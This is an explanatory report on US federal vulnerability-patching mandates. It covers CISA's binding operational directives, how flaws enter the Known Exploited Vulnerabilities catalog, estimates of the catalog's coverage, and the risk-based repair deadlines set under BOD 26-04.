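# CISA's Binding Directives and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog as Narrow Mandates

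## What binding operational directives are and whom they bind

A binding operational directive (BOD) is a standing order from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that requires civilian federal agencies to take specific steps to secure their computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, writes these directives and oversees how agencies carry them out. The best-known directive, BOD 22-01 of November 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of security flaws that attackers have used. Each entry carried a deadline for agencies to deal with the flaw. On 10 June 2026, CISA revoked BOD 22-01 and replaced it with BOD 26-04, but kept the catalog.

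Unlike binding operational directives, most computer security rules leave the particular fixes to the institution's judgment. They require it to assess its risks, write policies and choose protective measures. Whether the narrower kind of order gets better results matters for federal IT and for newer fields such as AI safety, where lawmakers face a similar choice between requiring a process and requiring a named fix.

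### Vulnerabilities, patches and scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their own activity. Developers had built it into thousands of other software packages, often without their customers knowing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that DHS set up to study major incidents, reconstructed the episode in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

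In 2013 the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted a new feature that allowed the software to look up data on other servers while it wrote a log entry. The feature had no protection against servers controlled by attackers, so anyone who could get suitably worded text into the log could make the machine fetch and run a program from a hostile server. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the problem to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache released a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, on 10 December. This was earlier than planned, because people were already discussing the flaw on Chinese social media and using Twitter to report attacks.

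Soon after the patch, researchers found more flaws in Log4j that required further upgrades. Each vendor whose product contained Log4j also had to produce its own update, and each user had to find where Log4j was running. One federal cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on the response. This work is called remediation, which means removing the risk from a vulnerability by patching, applying another prescribed fix, or taking the affected machine off the network.

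Apache published the flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228, on the day of the patch. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID publicly identifies one specific vulnerability, and the related Log4j flaws each received their own. An order to fix a particular flaw depends on these identifiers because the agency, the software vendor and whoever checks the work all need to refer to the same flaw.

Exploitation is an attacker's actual use of a vulnerability. The Alibaba engineer's report included a proof of concept, which showed that an attack would work, but that does not count as exploitation. Real attacks soon followed. Five days after the disclosure, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second, although observers struggled to tell hostile traffic from scans by well-meaning researchers.

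Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, gave Log4Shell the maximum Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score of 10.0 because an attack was simple, needed no special privileges and required no action from a user. The CVSS base score rates severity from such features of the flaw itself and does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting it.

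Log4Shell is a slightly misleading example because it had both a top severity score and real attackers. CISA's guidance accompanying *BOD 22-01* says that under 4 percent of all vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited, and that attackers often combine several flaws with middling or low scores, using one to get in and others to extend their access. Even for Log4Shell, the score was only a loose guide to exploitation. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board had found, somewhat to its surprise, less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it noted that nobody keeps authoritative figures.

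### Who issues directives and who must obey them

Congress created the power to issue directives in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The relevant sections, 3552 to 3554 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents* (2024), define a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. DHS therefore does not need proof that someone has attacked an agency before it issues a directive.

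The power to issue directives formally belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. Congress required directives to follow OMB's security policies and allowed the OMB Director to revise or repeal any that do not. The Secretary must also ensure that no directive conflicts with NIST's mandatory standards for federal systems. OMB is responsible for holding agencies to account, so CISA can issue a directive but relies on OMB for much of the pressure on agencies to comply.

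The head of each agency is responsible for complying with the directives. The statute defines an agency broadly, including executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It leaves out the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned laboratories that contractors run. Congress and the courts also fall outside the definition because they are not part of the executive branch. CISA was tracking the compliance of 99 civilian agencies when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the system in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

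The main exemptions from directives are for two kinds of system. The first is "national security systems", which include systems used for intelligence work, military command, cryptology related to national security, or weapons, and systems that hold classified information. A system also qualifies if a military or intelligence mission directly depends on it, but Congress excluded routine administrative applications, such as payroll and logistics, from this criterion. The second is other systems run by or for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, if a compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on their mission. CISA calls the rest the federal civilian executive branch, and "civilian agencies" below means the agencies operating those remaining systems.

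The directives affect private companies only indirectly. BOD 22-01 covered federal systems that outside firms hosted on an agency's behalf, but the agency remained responsible for them. BOD 26-04, which the security firm Red Sky Alliance republished as *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, does not bind contractors unless their contracts require compliance. Agencies must, however, review those contracts and determine what changes they need, as the law firm Wiley told its clients in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Businesses with no federal systems are free to ignore the catalog, as are state and local governments. When CISA announced BOD 22-01, it "strongly" recommended that they use the catalog but could not require them to.

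### Emergency directives

A year after FISMA, Congress gave DHS a second instrument, the emergency directive. Like a binding operational directive, it is compulsory and exempts the same systems, but DHS issues it quickly against a particular danger. The threshold is higher because the threat, vulnerability or incident must represent a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security. If it does, the Secretary may order "any lawful action" in the operation of the affected system. The Secretary must give reasons, state how long the order will last, choose the least intrusive means available and keep the order as short as practicable. DHS must also report to Congress each year on its use of the power. A separate statute delegates this power to CISA's director.

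A binding operational directive and an emergency directive can apply to the same flaw at the same time, as they did with Log4Shell. CISA added the flaw to the catalog on 10 December 2021, which obliged agencies to remediate it under BOD 22-01. A week later it also issued an emergency directive, *ED 22-02*. CISA explained that many products containing Log4j still had no update from their vendors, and agencies needed instructions for the meantime. Agencies had to find the affected software in systems that took input from the internet, and then patch it, apply one of CISA's temporary measures or remove it. They also had to assume that intruders had already got in, and look for them. CISA closed the emergency directive in April 2022 and left the remaining work to BOD 22-01.

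### The process framework around the directives

Directives are a small part of FISMA. The Act mostly sets up what policy writers call a process framework, which requires an institution to have policies, controls and assessments but lets it choose the specific fixes. Each agency must run an agency-wide security program that includes periodic risk assessments, staff training, testing at least once a year, incident-handling procedures and a process for correcting weaknesses. Its policies must "cost-effectively reduce information security risks to an acceptable level", and the agency determines even the minimum acceptable configuration of a system.

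NIST supplies much of the detail. Its Special Publication 800-53 lists security and privacy controls, from access rights to physical protection, and agencies select and adapt the ones that suit each system. One control covers fixing flaws, but each agency sets its own deadline for doing so.

A directive adds to these duties without replacing them. In 2021, CISA told agencies that the catalog would help them set priorities but would not release them from dealing with other vulnerabilities.

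### The patching orders from 2015 to 2026

Directives have covered many subjects. According to GAO, the eight that DHS had issued by early 2020 included orders to remove products of the Russian security company Kaspersky, to improve email and web security, and to protect the government's most valuable systems. Four directives led to the present rules on patching.

- **May 2015:** *BOD 15-01*, which FCW's *DHS orders faster patching from federal agencies* (2019) describes as the first directive of its kind, required agencies to fix within 30 days the critical vulnerabilities that DHS's weekly scans found on their internet-facing systems.
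- **April 2019:** CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it, extended the duty to vulnerabilities in the next severity band, "high", and started the clock at the moment of detection.
- **November 2021:** BOD 22-01 added a duty to fix whatever CISA placed in the catalog, on internal machines as well as internet-facing ones, while BOD 19-02 stayed in force beside it.
- **June 2026:** BOD 26-04 revoked both of those orders and, as CISA (2026) explained in its announcement, ties the urgency of a fix to four facts: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them.

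The main change in this sequence came in 2021, when exploitation replaced severity as the reason for acting. *BOD 16-02* had set a small precedent in 2016. Responding to threats against firewalls and similar network equipment, DHS used it to declare a particular set of vulnerabilities critical regardless of their CVSS scores, which brought them under the 2015 order. The 2026 directive keeps exploitation as one consideration among several. Part of CISA's reasoning was that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

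### What makes a mandate narrow

A narrow mandate is a duty that covers a specific object, sets a deadline, and can be checked by someone other than the party bound. The catalog entry for Log4Shell is a clear example. It covered CVE-2021-44228 and set a deadline of 24 December 2021, according to a copy of the entry held by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). An outsider with enough access could check whether a given machine still ran a vulnerable version of Log4j.

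The third property needs a qualification, because process frameworks also have outside checks. Under FISMA, an agency's inspector general or an independent auditor evaluates its security program every year. But the evaluator tests a representative subset of systems and has to judge whether policies and practices are effective, and competent people can disagree about that. There is much less room to disagree about whether a machine has a particular patch. CISA's own scans, however, look at agency networks from the outside, so they could never confirm every repair that BOD 22-01 required on internal machines.

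BOD 22-01 also contained broad requirements. It first required agencies to review and update their vulnerability management procedures within 60 days. Those procedures had to establish a process for ongoing remediation, assign roles and responsibilities, define the steps for a prompt response, provide for internal validation and enforcement, and set up tracking and reporting. Apart from the 60-day limit, these duties resemble those in a process framework, and an agency could have performed all of them without fixing any flaws. They had a practical purpose, since an agency will struggle to meet the catalog's deadlines if nobody is responsible for reading the catalog. BOD 26-04 repeats them almost word for word. It also requires agencies to identify and label their machines in much greater detail, partly because the time allowed for a fix now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the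 internet.

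## How a vulnerability gets onto the catalog, and what the catalog leaves out

Under BOD 22-01, CISA used three published tests to choose which vulnerabilities agencies had to fix. A vulnerability must have a CVE ID, CISA must have reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear way to fix it. CISA kept these tests when it replaced the directive. Eight days after issuing BOD 26-04, CISA (2026) repeated them in a bulletin that invited readers to propose new entries.

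### The tests for admission

The need for a CVE ID rarely keeps a flaw out of the catalog for long. Members of the CVE Program, including software vendors, open-source projects and research groups, assign the IDs. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the program with CISA's sponsorship. A member can reserve an ID before publishing any details, so CISA sometimes lists a flaw whose official CVE record is still empty.

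For the evidence test, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A failed attempt counts, even if the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proofs of concept do not count. An entry therefore shows that somebody has tried to exploit the flaw, but not that they succeeded.

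An entry also does not show that attacks are continuing. CISA will list a flaw of any age if it has an accurate report of exploitation, because it does not assume that everyone has patched or retired their old products. In December 2025 it added CVE-2018-4063, a flaw in Sierra Wireless networking equipment whose identifier was seven years old.

For most entries, the fix is a vendor update. If the vendor no longer supports the product, or no update is possible, the clear action is to take it off the network.

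Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, adds a fourth condition in *KEVology*, a 2026 report for the security firm runZero. He says the flaw must be relevant to federal civilian interests, and he attributes this condition to BOD 22-01. The directive's own list of conditions does not include it, although the directive did describe the catalog as covering flaws that "carry significant risk to the federal enterprise". The condition seems credible as an account of how CISA decides. Beardsley reads relevance broadly, to include critical infrastructure and sometimes systems that allied or state governments run, but the condition still gives CISA some discretion that a reader of the three published tests would not expect.

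### How CISA gathers and checks evidence

Most evidence of exploitation comes directly from security vendors, researchers and partners, including other governments. CISA meets with whoever reports an attack to review the evidence. It also lists vulnerabilities it finds while helping victims of an incident, and it pays for threat-intelligence services that record malware and attacks on honeypots. In May 2026, CISA added a web form for nominating entries (CISA, 2026).

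CISA's analysts also search public sources every day. They accept a vendor's statement that attackers are exploiting its product. When the claim comes from a news outlet, an academic paper or another company's press release, they check the wording and trace it to the original source. If they still have doubts, they leave the flaw off the catalog and keep an internal note in case better evidence turns up.

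This system depends on people being willing to report. Beardsley says some vendors share details quickly because a listing pushes their customers to patch, while others hold back to protect their reputations. Two equally exploited flaws could therefore reach the catalog at different times, or one might never reach it.

CISA aims to update the catalog within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that a vulnerability has been exploited, but it may not have that evidence until long after the first attack.

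Once CISA lists a flaw, it almost always stays listed. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update causes a serious unforeseen problem that is worse than the flaw, and restores the entry once the vendor has solved the problem. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, which checks the catalog every hour, recorded no removals between 21 October and 24 November 2026. It did record that CISA added a flaw in Synology storage software on 18 November and changed its ransomware field from "Unknown" to "Known" five days later.

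### A catalog entry, field by field

Beardsley reproduces the entry for CVE-2025-14847, a flaw in the database software MongoDB. The fields are typical.

| Field | Content of the MongoDB entry |
|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2025-14847 |
| Vendor and product | MongoDB; MongoDB and MongoDB Server |
| Name | A short technical title: the software mishandles inconsistent length values |
| Date added | 29 December 2025 |
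| Description | Someone who has not logged in may be able to read leftover data in the server's memory |
| Required action | Follow the vendor's instructions and BOD 22-01's guidance for cloud services, or stop using the product if no fix is available |
| Due date | 19 January 2026 |
| Known use in ransomware campaigns | Unknown |
| Notes | A warning that other products may contain the flaw, with links to MongoDB's bug report and the national database record |
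| Weakness type | CWE-130, a standard code for this kind of programming error |

A catalog entry does not name the attackers or their victims, or give the evidence for the attack. Beardsley says this evidence is confidential in rare cases. It is therefore much easier for an outsider to check whether an agency fixed a flaw than whether CISA was right to list it. The entry also has no standard machine-readable product code, and for some flaws the product field reads only "Multiple Products", so agencies must work out which of their machines the entry covers.

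CISA has kept this format under BOD 26-04 but changed the required action. A copy of the feed that Voidly (2026) published in November includes a Check Point firewall flaw, added on 13 November with a due date of 16 November. The entry refers agencies to the new directive and to CISA's requirements for checking whether an intruder has already got in, and it makes agencies responsible for judging each machine's exposure to the internet.

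### Why a short list is useful

Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. CISA estimated that they had exploited under 4 percent, at a time when the national database held more than 160,000. An agency that worked through the database in order, or started with the highest severity scores, would spend much of its time on flaws that nobody was exploiting.

The database has since grown very quickly. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Cornelißen also cites a separate tracker that had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new vulnerabilities with the help of AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.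 Among flaws that AI discovered, the share was about 1 percent in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

The difference between 4 percent and 1.4 percent does not mean that attackers have become less active, because CISA's figure included flaws that had been public for years, whereas attackers have had only weeks to use some of those recorded in 2026. The way people count flaws has also changed. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, deliberately omits the ratio of exploited to recorded flaws. Its stated reason is that more organizations can now issue CVE IDs, so the total can rise without any change in what attackers do.

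The number of exploited flaws is rising. Google's threat researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). CISA has also been adding entries faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, 45 percent above its figure of 224 for 2025. 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison* shows that the catalog grew from 1,488 entries in mid-January to 1,807 on 30 November. That is still a small number to deal with, given that the CVE Program recorded about 300 flaws for every one that CISA added in 2026.

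### Coverage and efficiency

A short list is only useful if it contains the right flaws. Researchers judge this with two measures:

- **Coverage** = exploited vulnerabilities on the list ÷ all exploited vulnerabilities
- **Efficiency** = exploited vulnerabilities on the list ÷ all vulnerabilities on the list

Raising coverage tends to lower efficiency, and vice versa. Suppose that attackers exploit 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities. An agency that fixes all 100,000 has 100 percent coverage but 1.4 percent efficiency. If it fixes only ten, all of them exploited, it has 100 percent efficiency but 0.7 percent coverage.

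CISA's efficiency should be close to 100 percent because it requires evidence of exploitation before it lists a vulnerability. Its coverage is harder to calculate because nobody has a complete list of exploited vulnerabilities, but a longer list can serve as a stand-in. Jericho, a blogger who works on the vulnerability database VulnDB, reports in *Miggo, KEV, and FUD; They Still Don’t Get It* (2026) that VulnCheck's own catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities had 4,691 entries on 30 March 2026. CISA's catalog had roughly 1,555 entries at about the same time, calculated from the monthly additions in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*. If VulnCheck's list were complete and included every one of CISA's entries, CISA's coverage would be 1,555 ÷ 4,691, or 33 percent. It would be lower if some of CISA's entries were missing from VulnCheck's list.

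The answer changes a great deal with the choice of stand-in. Jericho's post also gives figures for the security firms Flashpoint and Fortinet.

| Stand-in for "all exploited vulnerabilities", March 2026 | Size | CISA's coverage at most |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's catalog | 4,691 | 33% |
| Flashpoint's catalog | 6,855 | 23% |
| Fortinet's records of network activity that matches a known attack | 20,604 | 8% |

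The Fortinet figure is the least reliable of these. It comes from automated sensors, and Jericho notes that other specialists doubt whether all the matches are real attacks.

*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, a study by Cisco and the security research firm Cyentia Institute, also relied on sensor data, from 9.6 million machines and other assets. It found that a flaw listed in the catalog was almost certainly a real threat, but that about 94 percent of the vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation were not listed.

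That figure probably rests on a broader definition of exploitation than CISA's. At the time of the study, CISA had listed 0.5 percent of just over 200,000 published vulnerabilities, or about 1,000. If those were 6 percent of all exploited flaws, the total would be nearly 17,000, or 8 percent of everything published. CISA's own estimate of the exploited share was under 4 percent. Even by that estimate, the catalog's coverage is low, since 4 percent of 160,000 is 6,400, more than three times the number of entries today.

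Cyentia also found that the typical organization had ten times the capacity it needed to keep up with new entries. This helps explain why a deadline for every entry was workable. It also suggests that many organizations could handle a longer list, although CISA has been adding entries faster since then.

### Why CISA leaves out exploited vulnerabilities

The catalog omits many exploited flaws because they fail its admission tests. Some have no CVE ID, at least for a time. Others have only weak evidence of exploitation, or affect software that CISA does not consider relevant to civilian agencies.

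CISA lists a flaw only if it has a clear fix, and this rule leads to the catalog's most awkward omissions. Criminals have used the Windows flaw CVE-2022-21894 in malware called BlackLotus, but CISA had still not listed it when Beardsley wrote his report in early 2026. The National Security Agency has published a guide to reducing the risk, but following it takes effort and expertise. If CISA listed a flaw in a core part of Windows that had no straightforward fix, agencies might have to stop using Windows, which would leave millions of federal employees without a working computer. An emergency directive is better suited to such flaws because it can order temporary measures.

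It is not always clear which test an omitted flaw has failed. OpenEMR is a free medical records system that, by one estimate, 100,000 healthcare providers use. In November 2026, VulnCheck published a large batch of vulnerabilities in it and set up honeypots in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came within a day. Over the next 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks using eight flaws. As of 4 December, VulnCheck's own catalog listed all eight and CISA's listed none. The flaws had CVE IDs, and CISA accepts honeypot attacks as exploitation. CISA may have doubted the flaws' relevance to federal agencies or may not have finished checking the evidence. Baines works for VulnCheck, which has an interest in showing that its catalog is more complete.

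VulnCheck can list more because it aims to detect attacks. It does not require a vulnerability to have a fix or a connection to the federal government, and its customers can ignore any entry. CISA lists fewer partly because each entry legally obliges more than 100 agencies to act. Beardsley calls each entry "a million-dollar bug" and says that a mistaken listing would waste public money and damage CISA's reputation.

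The European catalogs include few of the exploited vulnerabilities missing from CISA's. On 30 November 2026, 0dayNews found 92 entries in the catalog of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and 30 in that of CIRCL, a Luxembourg response center. Together they contained only 25 vulnerabilities that CISA had not listed.

### The claim that the catalog misses 88 percent of exploits

Miggo Security's *Missing 88% of Exploits*, published in November 2025, examined more than 24,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and matched 572 of them with exploits. About 88 percent of those 572, or roughly 500, were not in CISA's catalog. The percentage has been widely quoted, including in the BetaNews headline *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*.

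Jericho points out that Miggo counted flaws for which someone had posted exploit code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, rather than flaws that anyone had used in an attack. CISA deliberately excludes vulnerabilities that have only a proof of concept, so it would have broken its own rules by listing them on that basis. Miggo acknowledged that a public exploit does not guarantee an attack, but still presented the missing entries as a shortcoming of the catalog.

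Jericho also questions the sample, which came from a GitHub database that includes many flaws in hobby projects few organizations run. VulnDB had 1,215 entries for one hobbyist's software. Researchers had also reported some of these flaws more than once, and each report received its own CVE ID. Other evidence indicates that the catalog's coverage is low, but the 88 percent figure does not measure that coverage.

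Miggo argues more convincingly that a list limited to vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks will always be somewhat late, because attackers can now use AI to write or adapt exploit code within minutes.

### How many entries let an attacker straight in

Every entry on the catalog meets the same tests, but the flaws are not equally dangerous. Beardsley wanted to know how many would let an attacker take over a machine from the internet without any help from its users. He used the individual ratings that make up each flaw's CVSS score, and counted a flaw only if it met four conditions:

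- an attacker can reach it over a network;
- the attacker needs no account or special privileges;
- no user has to do anything, such as open a file;
- a successful attack has a high impact on integrity, meaning that the attacker can make serious changes to the system or its data.

Of the 1,488 entries in the catalog on 14 January 2026, 483 (32 percent) met all four criteria. For example, a flaw in WatchGuard's Firebox firewall met them, but one in the Chromium browser did not, because the victim has to visit a malicious page. Many of the remaining flaws are useful to attackers once they have a foothold.

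This quick filter excludes the MongoDB flaw because an attacker can read data but not change it, even though anyone on the network can exploit the flaw without logging in. The filter also doesn't account for how attackers combine flaws. Still, the result supports Beardsley's advice that organizations outside the federal government should not treat every entry as equally urgent. Agencies had much less room to make such distinctions under BOD 22-01, but BOD 26-04 requires them to make some.

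### Listing attacks or predicting them

CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have targeted it. The main alternative is to estimate which flaws attackers will use next. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free statistical model, produces a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit each published vulnerability in the next 30 days.

The catalog and EPSS scores often point to different flaws. In 0dayNews' figures for 30 November 2026, 710 of CISA's 1,807 entries had an EPSS score below 10 percent, and 167 of those were below 1 percent. An agency that fixed only flaws with an EPSS score of at least 50 percent would have skipped 1,115 entries, or 62 percent of the catalog. If it had instead fixed only flaws with a CVSS severity score of at least 7, where the "high" band begins, it would have skipped 224.

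A low EPSS score for a listed flaw is not necessarily a mistake, because the score forecasts exploitation in the coming month, while the catalog entry records an attack that may have happened years ago. But EPSS also depends on the quality of the attack data its developers train it on. Jericho gives the example of a flaw in an obscure hobby project, which one version of EPSS scored at 48 percent even though hardly anyone runs the software.

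In 2025 NIST proposed a related metric for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". It uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already exploited it. In simplified form, if the scores for successive 30-day periods are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the estimate is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If EPSS gives a flaw a 5 percent chance of being exploited in each of twelve periods, the estimated chance that it was exploited at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Adding up such estimates over many flaws could indicate how many exploited vulnerabilities a catalog is missing. However, the calculation treats each period as independent, and any errors in EPSS carry over into it.

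Prediction would help most with flaws that attackers are slow to exploit. According to CISA's 2021 figures, attackers used 42 percent of exploited vulnerabilities on the day they became public, which leaves almost no time for a forecast to be useful. Attackers first used about a quarter of them more than 28 days after disclosure, and for these a good forecast could give agencies several weeks' warning.

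A compulsory deadline is harder to base on a forecast than on a confirmed attack. Someone would have to choose the probability at which patching becomes mandatory, and because the scores change daily, a flaw could rise above that threshold and fall back below it before an agency had finished patching. A confirmed attack gives CISA a fixed reason for the order and a definite date from which to set the deadline.

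## How the repair deadlines are set

CISA has changed how it sets deadlines twice since 2019. BOD 19-02 based them on the flaw's severity score, and BOD 22-01 used the due date CISA listed in each catalog entry. BOD 26-04 bases them on both the flaw and the machine it affects, so an agency can have three days to fix a vulnerability on one server and 60 days to fix it on another.

### The deadlines before 2026

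Under BOD 19-02, CISA gave agencies 15 calendar days to fix a critical vulnerability on an internet-facing system and 30 to fix a high-severity one. If an agency was late, CISA sent it a partly completed remediation plan that listed the overdue vulnerabilities. The agency had three working days to complete and return the plan, explaining what was preventing the fix, what it was doing to limit the risk and when it expected to finish.

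BOD 22-01 based its default deadlines on the age of a flaw's CVE ID rather than the flaw's severity. CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws in the catalog, but six months for those with CVE IDs from before 2021. It could adjust these periods in cases of "grave risk" to the federal government. The first due dates were 17 November 2021 for the newer flaws and 3 May 2022 for the older ones (CISA, 2022). The older flaws were not necessarily less dangerous, since attackers had exploited them too. Agencies probably got more time for them because there were so many to fix at once.

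Agencies had to meet the date on each catalog entry, and CISA often set a date other than the two-week default. The Log4Shell entry of December 2021 allowed 14 days, while the MongoDB entry four years later allowed 21. Beardsley and his colleague Colin Dupreay, writing for runZero, say that most deadlines were two or three weeks but a few were one or three days. They call this variation "a little mysterious", although Beardsley used to run the catalog. Grave risk would explain the deadlines shorter than two weeks, but not the three-week ones.

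Very short deadlines became more common in early 2026. AI OSINT's anonymous analysis of CISA's public data, *CISA KEV in early 2026 shows an unusual cluster* (2026), found that 8 of the 47 entries added by 4 March were due within three days, compared with 1 of 267 in the same weeks of the previous four years. By 10 June, runZero had counted 31 entries with a three-day deadline. CISA was therefore already requiring very fast repairs before BOD 26-04, but it had not published a rule for deciding which flaws needed them.

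### Four questions about each flaw

The new rule draws on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that produces a decision about when to act instead of a numerical score. It consists of four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability research center at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the definitions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed? It is if untrusted people, or people who have not logged in, can reach it over a public network such as the internet. Its physical location does not matter.
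- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers automate the exploit? They must be able to automate four stages reliably: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
- Does the exploit give total control of the software? Obtaining all the information on the system also counts as total. If attackers gain only limited control or information, or have only a small chance of gaining total control, the impact is partial.

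Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), each agency judges the exposure of its own machines, using separate guidance. CISA answers the questions about catalog status, automation and control for every CVE ID and publishes the answers through services such as its Vulnrichment program.

### The sixteen combinations

Four questions with two possible answers each produce 16 combinations. CERT/CC's table gives the deadline for every one.

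| In the catalog? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
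| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

If total control counts as a "yes", any combination with at least three yeses has a three-day deadline. Chris Butera, CISA's acting executive assistant director for cybersecurity, explained the rule to reporters the same way, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

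Some guides to the directive misstate the three-day deadline. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, says it applies to flaws that meet all four conditions, although her copy of the table shows four other combinations with the same deadline. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) applies it too broadly, to every listed flaw that gives total control, but an agency has 14 days if the machine is internal and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

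A catalog listing shortens the deadline more than any other single answer. A listing alone sets a deadline of 14 days, exposure or automation alone sets one of 60 days, and total control alone lets the fix wait until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Every listed flaw must be fixed within 14 days, regardless of how old its CVE ID is.

However, agencies now have more time to fix some flaws that are not in the catalog. Under BOD 19-02, they had 15 days to fix any critical flaw on an internet-facing machine. They now have 60 days for such a flaw if it is unlisted, attackers cannot automate the exploit, and the exploit would give them only partial control.

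### The same flaw on two servers

Suppose nobody has yet exploited a flaw, but attackers could automate the exploit and take total control. An agency runs the affected software on a public web server and on an internal server that only its staff can reach. The agency has three days to fix the web server and 60 days to fix the internal one.

The agency can extend that deadline to 60 days as well by taking the web server off the public internet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, by lawyers at Covington, notes that the deadlines are meant to change as the facts change.

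If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, both servers need a fix within three days and a check for intruders. Disconnecting a server from the internet no longer extends the deadline, because three of the four answers are "yes" even for an internal machine.

### Forensic triage

A patch stops attackers from using a flaw again, but it does not remove an intruder who has already used it. BOD 26-04 therefore requires forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has compromised the machine, for the most dangerous listed flaws. These are the ones that give an attacker total control and either affect an exposed machine or can be exploited automatically.

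Agencies do not have to triage a flaw that is not in the catalog, even if it has a three-day repair deadline. This exemption makes sense as long as the catalog is up to date, but attackers may exploit a flaw before CISA has the evidence to list it.

CISA's implementation guidance divides the three days into steps, which Inside Privacy summarizes. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog.

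| Hours after listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage. If it does, call in the response team, work out which systems may be affected and set up communications that do not rely on them. |
| 2–24 | Save data that would disappear if the machine lost power, collect the other evidence, then apply critical patches. |
| 6–24 | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder. |
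| 24–48 | Look for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, ways for the intruder to return, and signs of data theft. |
| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate. |

The hourly schedule is a recommendation, but the three-day limit is compulsory. The guidance places evidence collection before patching because installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which erases its memory. An agency that patched first could destroy the best evidence of a break-in. The first step may be the hardest to staff because someone has to notice and assess a new entry within two hours, whenever CISA publishes it.

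### When the new deadlines take effect

According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA required agencies to update their vulnerability management policies immediately, revise their procedures within 60 days and meet the table's deadlines within 180 days. The 180 days end on 7 December 2026.

CISA was already setting different deadlines for different flaws before December. The newsletter ENKVA looked at five flaws that CISA added to the catalog between 11 and 16 June. Attackers could exploit four of them over the internet without logging in, and agencies had three days to fix those. The fifth, in a Cisco network management product, required a login, and agencies had two weeks to fix it.

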